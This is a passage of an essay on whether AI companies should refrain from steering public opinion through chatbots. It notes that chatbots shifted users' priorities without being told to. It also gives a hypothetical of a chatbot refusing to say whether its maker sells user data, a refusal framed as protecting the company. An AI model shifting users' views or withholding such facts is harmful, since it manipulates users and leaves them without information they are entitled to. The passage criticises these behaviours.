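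The restraint isn't guaranteed to bring opinion nearer to what it would have been without AI. If one company stops steering and its rival carries on, the result may resemble the referendum after the government shut down one chatbot. *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation* raises the same concern about debate, where behaving as one would in an ideal discussion may not be best when conditions are far from ideal. The case for restraint therefore has to rest on what a company may rightly do to its users rather than on where opinion ends up.

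Companies could also interpret the restraint in their own favour. Chatbots told not to advocate any values still shifted people's priorities, and a developer could notice such a shift, profit from it and truthfully say that it never instructed the chatbot to cause it. The restraint should therefore cover effects that a developer knows about and chooses to keep. It should not excuse withholding facts. If a chatbot refuses to tell users whether its maker sells their data because privacy is a contested subject, the refusal protects the company rather than the public's independence.
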